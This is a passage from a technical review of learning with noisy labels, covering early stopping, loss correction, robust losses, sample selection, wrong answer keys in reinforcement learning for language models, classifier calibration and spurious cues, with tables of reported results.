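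*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) lists test accuracies for plain cross-entropy training and several specialised methods. Forward correction adjusts the loss for known confusions between classes. Co-teaching trains only on examples with small losses, and DivideMix also gives new labels to the examples it flags as likely mislabelled.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric |
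|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 85.0% | 46.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 87.2% | 46.6% |
| Co-teaching | 89.5% | 85.7% | 67.4% | – | 51.8% |
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 74.6% |

DivideMix clearly outperforms plain training, while forward correction barely helps. A network that had memorised the wrong labels would score far below the plain network's 62.9% under 80% noise, so these are probably accuracies from the best point in training. If so, the baseline already has the benefit of stopping at the right time. The table does not show how much of DivideMix's advantage comes from its treatment of labels, because the method combines two networks, strong data augmentation and learning from unlabelled images. Its advantage was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real label errors, where it reached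 74.8% against 69.0% for plain training.

### Early stopping

Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the simplest method is to stop training before they memorise the errors. Knowing when to stop is difficult because a clean validation set may not exist. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) hold back part of the noisy dataset for validation. They measure accuracy on it after every epoch, stop after ten epochs without improvement, and keep the network that scored highest.

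For symmetric noise they prove that this works, given enough validation data. With $c$ classes and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, a network's error on noisy labels depends on its true error $R$ as follows:

$$R_{\text{noisy}} = R\left(1 - \frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, true error rates of 5% and 10% become 42.8% and 45.6% when measured on noisy validation labels. The better network still has the lower measured error as long as the noise is class-preserving, meaning the right label remains the most likely one for every input. If annotators label most wolves "dog", the noisy labels will favour a network that makes the same mistake.

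This guarantee doesn't hold for any other type of noise. When Toner and Storkey used noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree under 42% class-dependent noise, the chosen tree was 18 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Neural networks did much better than the theory guarantees. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, stopping training based on noisy labels matched or beat stopping based on clean labels in 93% of settings, allowing for the spread between runs.

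However, stopping early was sometimes worse than training to the end. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, a network with forward correction reached 84.6% accuracy when stopped early and 89.6% after the full run. Using a clean validation set to decide when to stop gave only 85.4%, so the main problem was probably the ten-epoch limit, which ended training before accuracy had finished rising.

Early-learning regularisation removes the need to choose when to stop training. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training example and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with that average. If the network has predicted "cat" for many epochs, this term counteracts the effect of a wrong "dog" label. The method assumes that the early predictions are mostly right, which is doubtful when the label errors follow a pattern that the network learns early.

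### Loss correction with a transition matrix

Loss correction lets the network predict the true class and then calculates which noisy label to expect. It needs a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ is labelled $j$. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $\tilde{y}$ is the given label, the forward-corrected loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sum_i T_{i\tilde{y}}\, p_i$$

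Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of cats as dogs and 20% of dogs as cats. If a network gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat, the corresponding probability of the label "cat" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the label is "dog", the corrected loss is $-\ln 0.26 = 1.35$, compared with 2.30 without correction. Over many similar images of cats, 80% of them labelled correctly, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 80%, while the corrected loss is lowest at the correct value of 100%.

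Correction can also change which class the network predicts. If annotators label 40% of dogs "cat" but never mislabel cats, an ambiguous image with a 60% chance of being a dog has only a 36% chance of being labelled "dog". A network that learned the noisy probabilities would predict "cat", while a corrected one would predict "dog". Symmetric, class-preserving noise never changes the order of the probabilities, so with unlimited data correction would improve only the confidence. This may be why forward correction shows its one clear gain in the table under class-dependent noise.

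In practice $T$ is usually unknown. One solution is a noise adaptation layer, which is added after the softmax, learns the transition probabilities along with the network, and is removed after training. Song and colleagues note that estimates of $T$ are poor when noise is heavy or no clean labels are available. Many researchers therefore blamed bad estimates for the weak results of loss correction.

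Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by giving forward correction the true matrix $T$ used to generate the noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy still peaked early and then declined. After long training it was no better than with uncorrected cross-entropy, so poor estimates of $T$ cannot have caused this failure.

This happens because the correction relies on averaging over many labels for similar inputs, while a large network can fit each image separately. Suppose one photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog". Its corrected loss is $-\ln(0.2\,p_{\text{cat}} + 0.8\,p_{\text{dog}})$, which keeps falling until $p_{\text{dog}} = 1$. The loss for that photograph is therefore lowest when the network is completely certain of the wrong label, just as it would be without correction. If the training set held 100 copies of the photograph, 80 labelled "cat" and 20 labelled "dog",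 the network could not fit them separately and the corrected loss would favour "cat".

The correction does weaken the pull of the wrong label. The gradient for the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{T_{k\tilde{y}}\,p_k}{\sum_i T_{i\tilde{y}}\,p_i}$$

where $q_k$ is the estimated probability that the true class is $k$, given the label. When the network gives "cat" 90%, the force raising the "dog" logit is 0.21 with correction and 0.90 without. At 99% for "cat", the forces are 0.03 and 0.99. A network that has learned the general pattern well can therefore resist a wrong label for a long time, but the force never reaches zero. Like many ordinary regularisers, forward correction mainly slows memorisation.

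Correction works much better when the network cannot fit individual labels. Feng and colleagues froze a network that had learned image features without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. They combined forward correction with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. With 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 42.9% for forward correction alone. But the restriction reduced accuracy on Clothing1M, where this method reached only 61.9%, below plain cross-entropy. In another experiment, when they increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten, accuracy with the true matrix rose towards that of training only on the correctly labelled examples, as expected from the averaging argument.

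### Noise-tolerant losses

Some loss functions are less sensitive to wrong labels and do not need a transition matrix. The simplest is $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the label. Summed over all $c$ possible labels, this loss equals $c - 1$ whatever the network predicts. Symmetric noise therefore only multiplies the average loss by a constant and adds another constant, as it does to the error rate in Toner and Storkey's formula. With class-preserving noise, the predictions that minimise the average loss on noisy labels also minimise it on clean ones.

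This tolerance makes learning harder. For a label with a predicted probability of 1%, the force on its logit is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only $p_y(1 - p_y)$, or about 0.01, under the tolerant loss. The network largely ignores labels that it finds implausible, including correct labels on difficult images. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and equals the tolerant loss at $q = 1$. With $q = 0.7$, the force in the example is about 0.04.

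Toner and Storkey measured how much these losses help with and without early stopping. The following accuracies are for symmetric noise. Early stopping, where used, relies on noisy validation labels, and the forward correction uses the true matrix.

| Dataset | Training | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | stopped early | 88.4% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
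| MNIST | full run | 34.2% | 66.6% | 86.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | stopped early | 83.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | full run | 49.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | stopped early | 59.5% | 72.7% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | full run | 37.2% | 64.2% | 54.4% |

Both specialised losses reduced the damage from long training, but neither prevented it. Forward correction still performed much better than plain cross-entropy after 100 to 150 epochs in these runs, whereas Feng and colleagues found that its advantage eventually disappeared. The two results are compatible if correction slows memorisation and Feng and colleagues trained long enough for the network to memorise the wrong labels anyway.

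Generalised cross-entropy can also fail badly. On a dataset of handwritten characters whose label noise varied between images, a network trained with it reached only 15% accuracy after the full run, compared with 92% for plain cross-entropy, probably because the network learned too little from the correct labels. A user without clean data cannot easily tell beforehand which loss will suit a dataset.

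### Selecting examples with small losses

Sample selection is meant to keep wrong labels out of training. Early in training, wrong labels usually have larger losses than correct ones, because they contradict the patterns the network is learning. Co-teaching uses two networks. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest losses, and the other network trains on them, because a single network that chose its own examples would reinforce its own mistakes. As training proceeds, the selected share falls from the whole batch to roughly one minus the noise rate, so the user needs an estimate of that rate.

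DivideMix estimates from the losses which labels are wrong. After a short period of ordinary training, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for probably correct labels and one for probably wrong ones. Each example then has an estimated probability $\lambda$ that its label is correct. The network trains on the images with a low $\lambda$ as if they had no labels, using its own guesses instead. For the others, it mixes the given label $\tilde{y}$ with the guess $q$:

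$$y_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\tilde{y} + (1 - \lambda)\,q$$

For an image labelled "dog" with $\lambda = 0.6$ and a prediction of 90% "cat", the new target is 64% "dog" and 36% "cat". The method again uses two networks, each of which sorts the data for the other.

Both methods assume that wrong labels produce larger losses than correct ones. This often holds under symmetric noise, but it is less reliable when errors follow a pattern, because a network can learn the pattern and give the errors small losses too. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists an accuracy of 74.2% for DivideMix on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, but 52.3% with 40% pair noise, where annotators confuse each class with just one other. Selection also tends to discard correctly labelled rare examples, because their losses are large too. Feldman's theory predicts that this will reduce accuracy on rare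 subgroups.

Replacing a label with the network's guess is also risky, because the network was trained on the same wrong labels. Fan and Li examined this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had got 40.2% of the labels wrong. Many of these wrong labels had low losses, which made them look correct. Among the examples that the method rated most likely to be correctly labelled, the network's guess matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was right only 74.7% of the time.

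They also compared the network's internal activations for each mislabelled image with the average activations of its wrongly assigned class and of its true class, using CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. After the first block of layers, 29% of the images were closer to the wrong class, and after the last block 99.7% were. Fan and Li therefore estimate the reliability of the label and of the guess separately, so that distrust of a label no longer automatically increases trust in the guess. This raised DivideMix's accuracy by a modest average of 0.8 points over ten settings with artificial noise.

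### Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

Wrong labels can also harm language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program rewards those that match an answer key. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the others in its group,

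$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. A wrong key can mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* Otherwise every answer earns zero and the question has no effect on training.

Several studies concluded that this kind of training tolerates a lot of noise. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and still reached 72.0% on the same test, compared with 75.9% without noise.

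Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute both conclusions. They inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers used by Shao and colleagues and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and the checking program had rejected other correct answers because they were written in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

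They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of mathematics tests than the same model trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, which suggests that it learned no mathematics from the wrong answers. With 10% wrong answers, the score fell by 1.5 points on average, and the drop grew steadily as the share of wrong answers increased. The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so they were easy for it to reproduce. During training, it received more than twice as much reward on them as on the correct answers.

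Five improved versions of GRPO gave no consistent protection when half the answers were wrong, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data. One was a form of forward correction that used the true noise rates. Its failure resembles that of the true transition matrix in image classification but has a different cause. The correction assumes that reward errors are independent of the question, whereas a wrong answer key rejects the right answer to its question every time.

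Zhu and Kang also studied real annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Others had already corrected the test examples, and Zhu and Kang rechecked them, so errors in the test set are unlikely to explain the difference. This is strong evidence that fixing labels can help, although the error rate in these training examples was unusually high.

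For random errors, the case for robustness remains good. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer to a given question changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If the checker makes random errors 20% of the time in both directions, $J$ is 0.6 and $p$ still falls to zero, but more slowly. But with a wrong key, the model never gets a reward for the right answer to that question, so $J$ is negative if the model can produce the wrong answer in the key, and zero if it can't.

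Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random grading errors when training on Python programming problems. With a chosen probability, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers, making a new random choice each time the model saw a problem. The average score stayed within 1 point of the score from clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The errors partly cancelled out because they changed from one pass to the next, unlike errors in a fixed answer key.

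In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reconcile the two sides by arguing that random errors mostly slow learning, while answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes lower its final accuracy. They also note exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training is short or penalises moving away from the original model.

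*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tolerance to wrong answers depends heavily on what a model learned beforehand, and not only on the type of error. The study replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, much as Zhu and Kang did, but found little loss in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, but Llama models deteriorated from 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in its earlier training data. At low noise rates the disagreement with Zhu and Kang may be small, since a loss of 1.5 points can count as either robustness or damage. The study also trained each model only on problems it already solved in some of its 16 attempts, so the model could produce the right answers from the start.

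Changing the labels during training may work better than changing the algorithm. Yang and colleagues found that, early in training, a model's most common answer became more accurate even on questions with wrong answer keys, because what it learned from other questions carried over. Their method replaces the key with this majority answer if the answer's share has been rising and it was usually the majority in earlier epochs. Across noise rates from 10% to 90%, this improved average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 3.9 points when the wrong keys were answers the model could produce, and by 3.6 points when they were not. In the second case, with half the keys wrong, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as ordinary GRPO achieved with 10% wrong keys. These experiments used a small model and, in most cases, only 800 training problems. The method also shares DivideMix's weakness,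 because a model that consistently prefers a wrong answer will replace a correct key with it.

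## Experiments on what makes classifiers over-confident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the networks then in use did not. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer image network from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy and its ECE was 16.5%.

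### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then varied four design choices one at a time.

| Change | Network | ECE | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | rose substantially | tended to fall |
| More filters per layer | ResNet with 14 layers | rose substantially | tended to fall |
| Batch normalisation added | Convolutional network with 6 layers | rose | fell slightly |
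| More weight decay | ResNet with 110 layers | fell | fell, then rose |

Larger networks were worse calibrated, but even the smallest were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation made calibration worse at both low and high learning rates. Guo and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is that batch normalisation speeds up training, so the network sooner reaches the stage where only its confidence is still growing.

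By contrast, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. ECE rose slightly only at the strongest settings, perhaps because the decay was interfering with the optimisation. The improvement agrees with the theory that a penalty on the weights limits the logits. It also means that tuning weight decay for accuracy will tend to leave the network over-confident. Guo and colleagues did not test dropout in this way.

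Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and both test error and test cross-entropy dropped at once. The cross-entropy then rose while the test error fell further, from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class. They concluded that it "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Stopping training at the lowest cross-entropy would have given better probabilities but an error rate two percentage points higher.

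Guo and colleagues explicitly did not claim causality, and they were right not to, because changing a network's depth also changes other things, including how soon it fits its training set. A deeper network might be more over-confident only because it spends more of its training enlarging margins that are already positive. Separating this effect from that of depth itself would require comparing networks of different sizes at the same training loss.

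### Newer image models

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would worsen as networks grew. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on 180 image models from 16 families. The largest vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were among the most accurate and best calibrated models. Neither family uses convolutions, the sliding filters that LeNet and ResNets rely on, and MLP-Mixers consist almost entirely of fully connected layers.

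Within most model families, the larger models made fewer errors than the smaller ones but had a somewhat higher ECE after temperature scaling. Size could not explain the differences between families, however. BiT models, which are ResNets trained first on a large labelled dataset, were less well calibrated at every size than vision transformers of equal accuracy.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences either. For one BiT model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with 1.3 million images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Longer training made models more accurate but worse calibrated, as in Guo and colleagues' training curve. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major factor, but the existing model families they compared also differ in training recipe.

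Measurement error complicates such comparisons. Minderer and colleagues divided predictions on 40,000 ImageNet test images equally among 100 bins, so each bin held 400. If a model reports 75% confidence throughout a bin and its true accuracy there is 75%, the measured gap will still average about 1.7 percentage points by chance. At 95% it will average about 0.9 points, so a more accurate model looks better calibrated even if both are perfectly calibrated. For one set of BiT models, ECE increased with classification error at some bin counts and decreased at others. This bias is much too small to explain the difference between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet, but it matters when models differ by a point or less.

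Small differences in calibration may also matter less than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models for a task such as medical screening, where the system can refer uncertain cases to a person at a fixed cost. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and the other's ECE was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model cost less to use as long as the system referred no more than 70% of cases.

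*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models are often under-confident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was worse calibrated than the older vision transformer on familiar data, though temperature scaling could correct this. On corrupted images and other shifted data, it had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE of the architectures compared. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so convolutions themselves probably do not cause poor calibration.

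Some models are still over-confident. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most vision-language models that stated their confidence in words had an ECE above 25%, mainly because of over-confidence. Smaller fine-tuned classifiers can also be over-confident on clean labels.

### Wrong labels can lower confidence or raise it

One classifier became under-confident when some of its training labels were wrong. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a text model with about 395 million parameters for tasks such as sending a support request to the right department. The training data were 2,818 short messages written and labelled by a language model. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and tested the classifier on 1,065 messages whose labels they left unchanged. In the last row of the table, each wrong label is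 the option that classifiers trained on clean labels most often confuse with the right one.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, symmetric | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, symmetric | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
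| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% noise the ECE was slightly lower than with clean labels, even though the classifier had switched from over-confidence to under-confidence.

Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, had found the same reversal in an image network. The network was over-confident when trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels, but under-confident when each label had a 30% chance of being corrupted. They also proved that, for a simple linear classifier with unlimited data, confidence settles at the share of training labels that are correct, so accuracy is higher than confidence if the test labels are cleaner than the training labels.

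Feng and colleagues, by contrast, analysed a network that has memorised every noisy label, assuming for simplicity that every possible input appears in the training set with a single label. Such a network assigns 100% confidence to every prediction, so its ECE equals its error rate. If it were right 66% of the time, it would be over-confident by 34 percentage points.

These results apply to different stages of training. A network is likely to be under-confident while it still averages over the wrong labels, and over-confident once it has memorised them.

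In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with 40% wrong labels, test accuracy peaked at 96.5% and ended at 65.9%. If average confidence was near 60% at the peak and near 100% at the end, the network would have gone from about 36 points under-confident to about 34 points over-confident. Average confidence would have equalled accuracy at some point in between, and a measurement taken then could have suggested good calibration.

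Zhao and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. Validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61 with noisy labels and epoch 172 with clean ones, so training on noisy labels stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels. They identify this early stopping as the main source of the under-confidence, and note that a large network trained for long enough should not be under-confident. In *ProSelfLC*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) likewise found that under severe noise, confidence is much lower than accuracy before the network starts to fit the wrong labels, and that more noise lowers confidence further.

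Part of the remaining disagreement comes from whether confidence is measured against the noisy labels or the true ones. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) reports that training on noisy labels makes over-confidence significantly worse, but it compares the network's probabilities with those of the noisy labels. Under 40% symmetric noise, no class can have more than a 60% chance of being the noisy label, so a network that assigns 80% probability to its predicted class is over-confident about the noisy label. The same network is under-confident about the true class if its predictions are correct 95% of the time.

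Khan and Misri's figures are weaker evidence for the effect of training than they first appear. Khan and Misri ran each noisy setting only once, although the changes in confidence were far larger than the differences between four runs on clean labels. They also did not measure how many wrong labels the classifier had memorised. More seriously, their training program also fitted temperatures on a tenth of the training messages, which contained the same share of wrong labels as the rest.

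Averaging over the noisy labels or fitting the temperature to them could each have produced most of the drop in confidence. At 40% noise, about 61% of the labels were still right. A classifier that averaged over the noisy labels would have had a confidence of about 57%, which is 61% of its confidence on clean data. A temperature fitted to noisy labels would have pulled the confidence towards the share of those labels that the classifier matched, which was about 50%. The observed confidence was 54%, between these two values. Zhao and colleagues found under-confidence without fitting a temperature to noisy labels, so averaging over noisy labels can cause it alone.

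Severe miscalibration can also occur without label noise. When Khan and Misri trained on only 143 clean messages for 54 epochs instead of 4, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, but ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 networks became more over-confident when trained on 50 images per class instead of 500, mostly because their accuracy fell while their confidence stayed high.

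### Temperature scaling and the labels it needs

Temperature scaling corrects average over-confidence or under-confidence very well when the held-out data are good. Guo and colleagues compared it with matrix scaling, which replaces the single temperature with a full matrix of weights applied to the logits. The table gives the ECE on test data.

| Dataset | Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
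|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.00% | 2.32% | 24.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| 20 News (articles) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
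| Reuters (articles) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

Guo and colleagues fitted matrix scaling on 5,000 images. With 100 classes, it has about 10,000 parameters, so it overfitted. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it is much less likely to overfit. It worked so well because most of the error was the same for every class. When they fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were almost equal.

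But the held-out labels need to be correct. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks on medical images with the original labels, then fitted the temperature on held-out data with 20% of the labels replaced at random. The figures are again ECE on clean test data.

| Dataset | No correction | Temperature from clean labels | Temperature from noisy labels | Noisy labels, adjusted for noise |
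|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | 4.51% | 1.35% | 11.84% | 1.26% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 1.69% | 0.61% | 16.50% | 1.41% |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 11.50% | 2.30% | 12.90% | 2.52% |

In all three cases, temperature scaling with noisy labels was worse than no correction. Wrong labels make the network look less accurate than it is, so the fitted temperature is too high. The chest X-ray network was right 66% of the time but agreed with only about 53% of the noisy labels. Lowering its average confidence to 53% would make it under-confident by 13 points, close to the measured ECE of 11.8%.

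Penso's adjustment uses the same relation between true and noisy error rates as Toner and Storkey's early stopping, but applies it to each confidence bin separately. It estimates the true accuracy in each bin from the accuracy measured on noisy labels, then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to these estimates. Calibrating with noisy labels is much easier than training on them, because calibration depends only on averages and doesn't require knowing which individual labels are wrong.

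The adjustment requires a known or estimated noise rate. When Penso estimated the rate from noisy training data, the adjustment usually still helped. It failed at low noise rates on the full ChestX-ray14 dataset, where more than 60% of images belong to the class "no finding". At 5% noise, the ECE was 12.9% with the adjustment and 5.7% with ordinary temperature scaling.

A single temperature also cannot correct opposite errors in different classes. When some classes had noisier labels than others, Zhao and colleagues found under-confidence on the noisier classes and over-confidence on the cleaner ones. Raising the temperature reduces the over-confidence but worsens the under-confidence. They fitted a separate temperature for each predicted class and limited how far it could move from the shared one. The limit matters because each class has fewer held-out examples to fit its temperature on.

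Finally, the held-out data used to fit the temperature must resemble the data the model will be used on. Minderer and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the models on versions with blur, pixelation and other corruptions. Calibration error generally rose with the severity of the corruption, with or without temperature scaling, but it rose more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. In most families, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on the corrupted photographs, although they were worse calibrated on ordinary ones.

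### Label smoothing, dropout at test time and ensembles

Label smoothing limits confidence during training. If the target for the given label is 90%, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives that label 90%, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without bound. But the limit does not depend on how often the network is right, so a network with 90% confidence on new images is calibrated only if its accuracy is about 90%.

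Under label noise, label smoothing can help or hurt depending on the stage of training. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a network that averages over the labels assigns the right class a probability of 60% without smoothing and about 54% with it, so smoothing makes its under-confidence worse. If the network goes on to memorise every label, smoothing limits its confidence to about 90%. At an accuracy of 66%, that would reduce the over-confidence from 34 percentage points to 24.

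For this reason, Wang, Hua and colleagues object to penalising confidence. Their method gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions, relying on them only after training has run for some time. It sharpens the predictions with a temperature below 1 before using them. They found this sharpening more effective than penalising confidence.

Ensembles and dropout at test time both lower confidence by averaging. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout at test time averages the results of running one network many times on the same input, with different units switched off each time. Guo and colleagues credit Gal and Ghahramani (2016) with connecting this procedure to a distribution over possible networks.

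If $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ of $M$ gives to class $k$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

An ensemble that averages its members' predictions can never be more confident than its members are on average. Suppose two networks give "cat" a probability of 95%, and a third gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%. Their average confidence is 93%, but the ensemble gives "cat" only 67%. If all three had given "cat" 95%, the ensemble would have too.

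Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces over-confidence where its members disagree, and needs no held-out labels. It can't help where they all make the same mistake with the same confidence, for example because they learned the same systematic label error. Networks sampled with dropout at test time share their weights, so their mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of separately trained networks. How much they disagree also depends on the chosen dropout rate.

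An ensemble can also become under-confident. Averaging predictions cannot make the ensemble more confident than its members are on average, so if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, its confidence will be too low. This may explain why combining ensembles with data augmentation can harm calibration, as Wen, Jerfel and colleagues found in 2021. Some forms of augmentation, such as training on blends of two images, lower the confidence of each member. Temperature scaling with a $T$ below 1 can correct the ensemble's under-confidence on data similar to the training data.

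Averaging should have the greatest advantage over a fixed temperature on unfamiliar data, because networks that agree on ordinary photographs may disagree on blurred ones. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared many methods under such shifts. As Minderer and colleagues recount, accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as the data moved further from the training set, and methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily do so on shifted data. Ensembles were the most robust, though their calibration also deteriorated. Minderer and colleagues later found that the effect of architecture was more predictable, since the model families best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs were also the best calibrated on several sets of unusual images, including drawings, sculptures and photographs selected to fool a ResNet.

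## Experiments with misleading cues in the training data

Researchers measure how much a network relies on a spurious cue by planting a cue in a dataset, or choosing a dataset with a known one, and training the network as usual. They then compare its accuracy on examples where the cue agrees with the label and examples where it does not.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

For their 2019 study, Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by placing birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird.

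| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. The cue is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as how many labels are wrong. Waterbirds gives better control because the researchers chose each background. In a third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is negation words such as "never", which are much more common in the contradictions.

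Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each image dataset (Waterbirds and CelebA) and BERT, a text model, on the MultiNLI sentences. They used the default regularisers: batch normalisation and a weak L2 penalty for the ResNet, and dropout for BERT. The networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% respectively.

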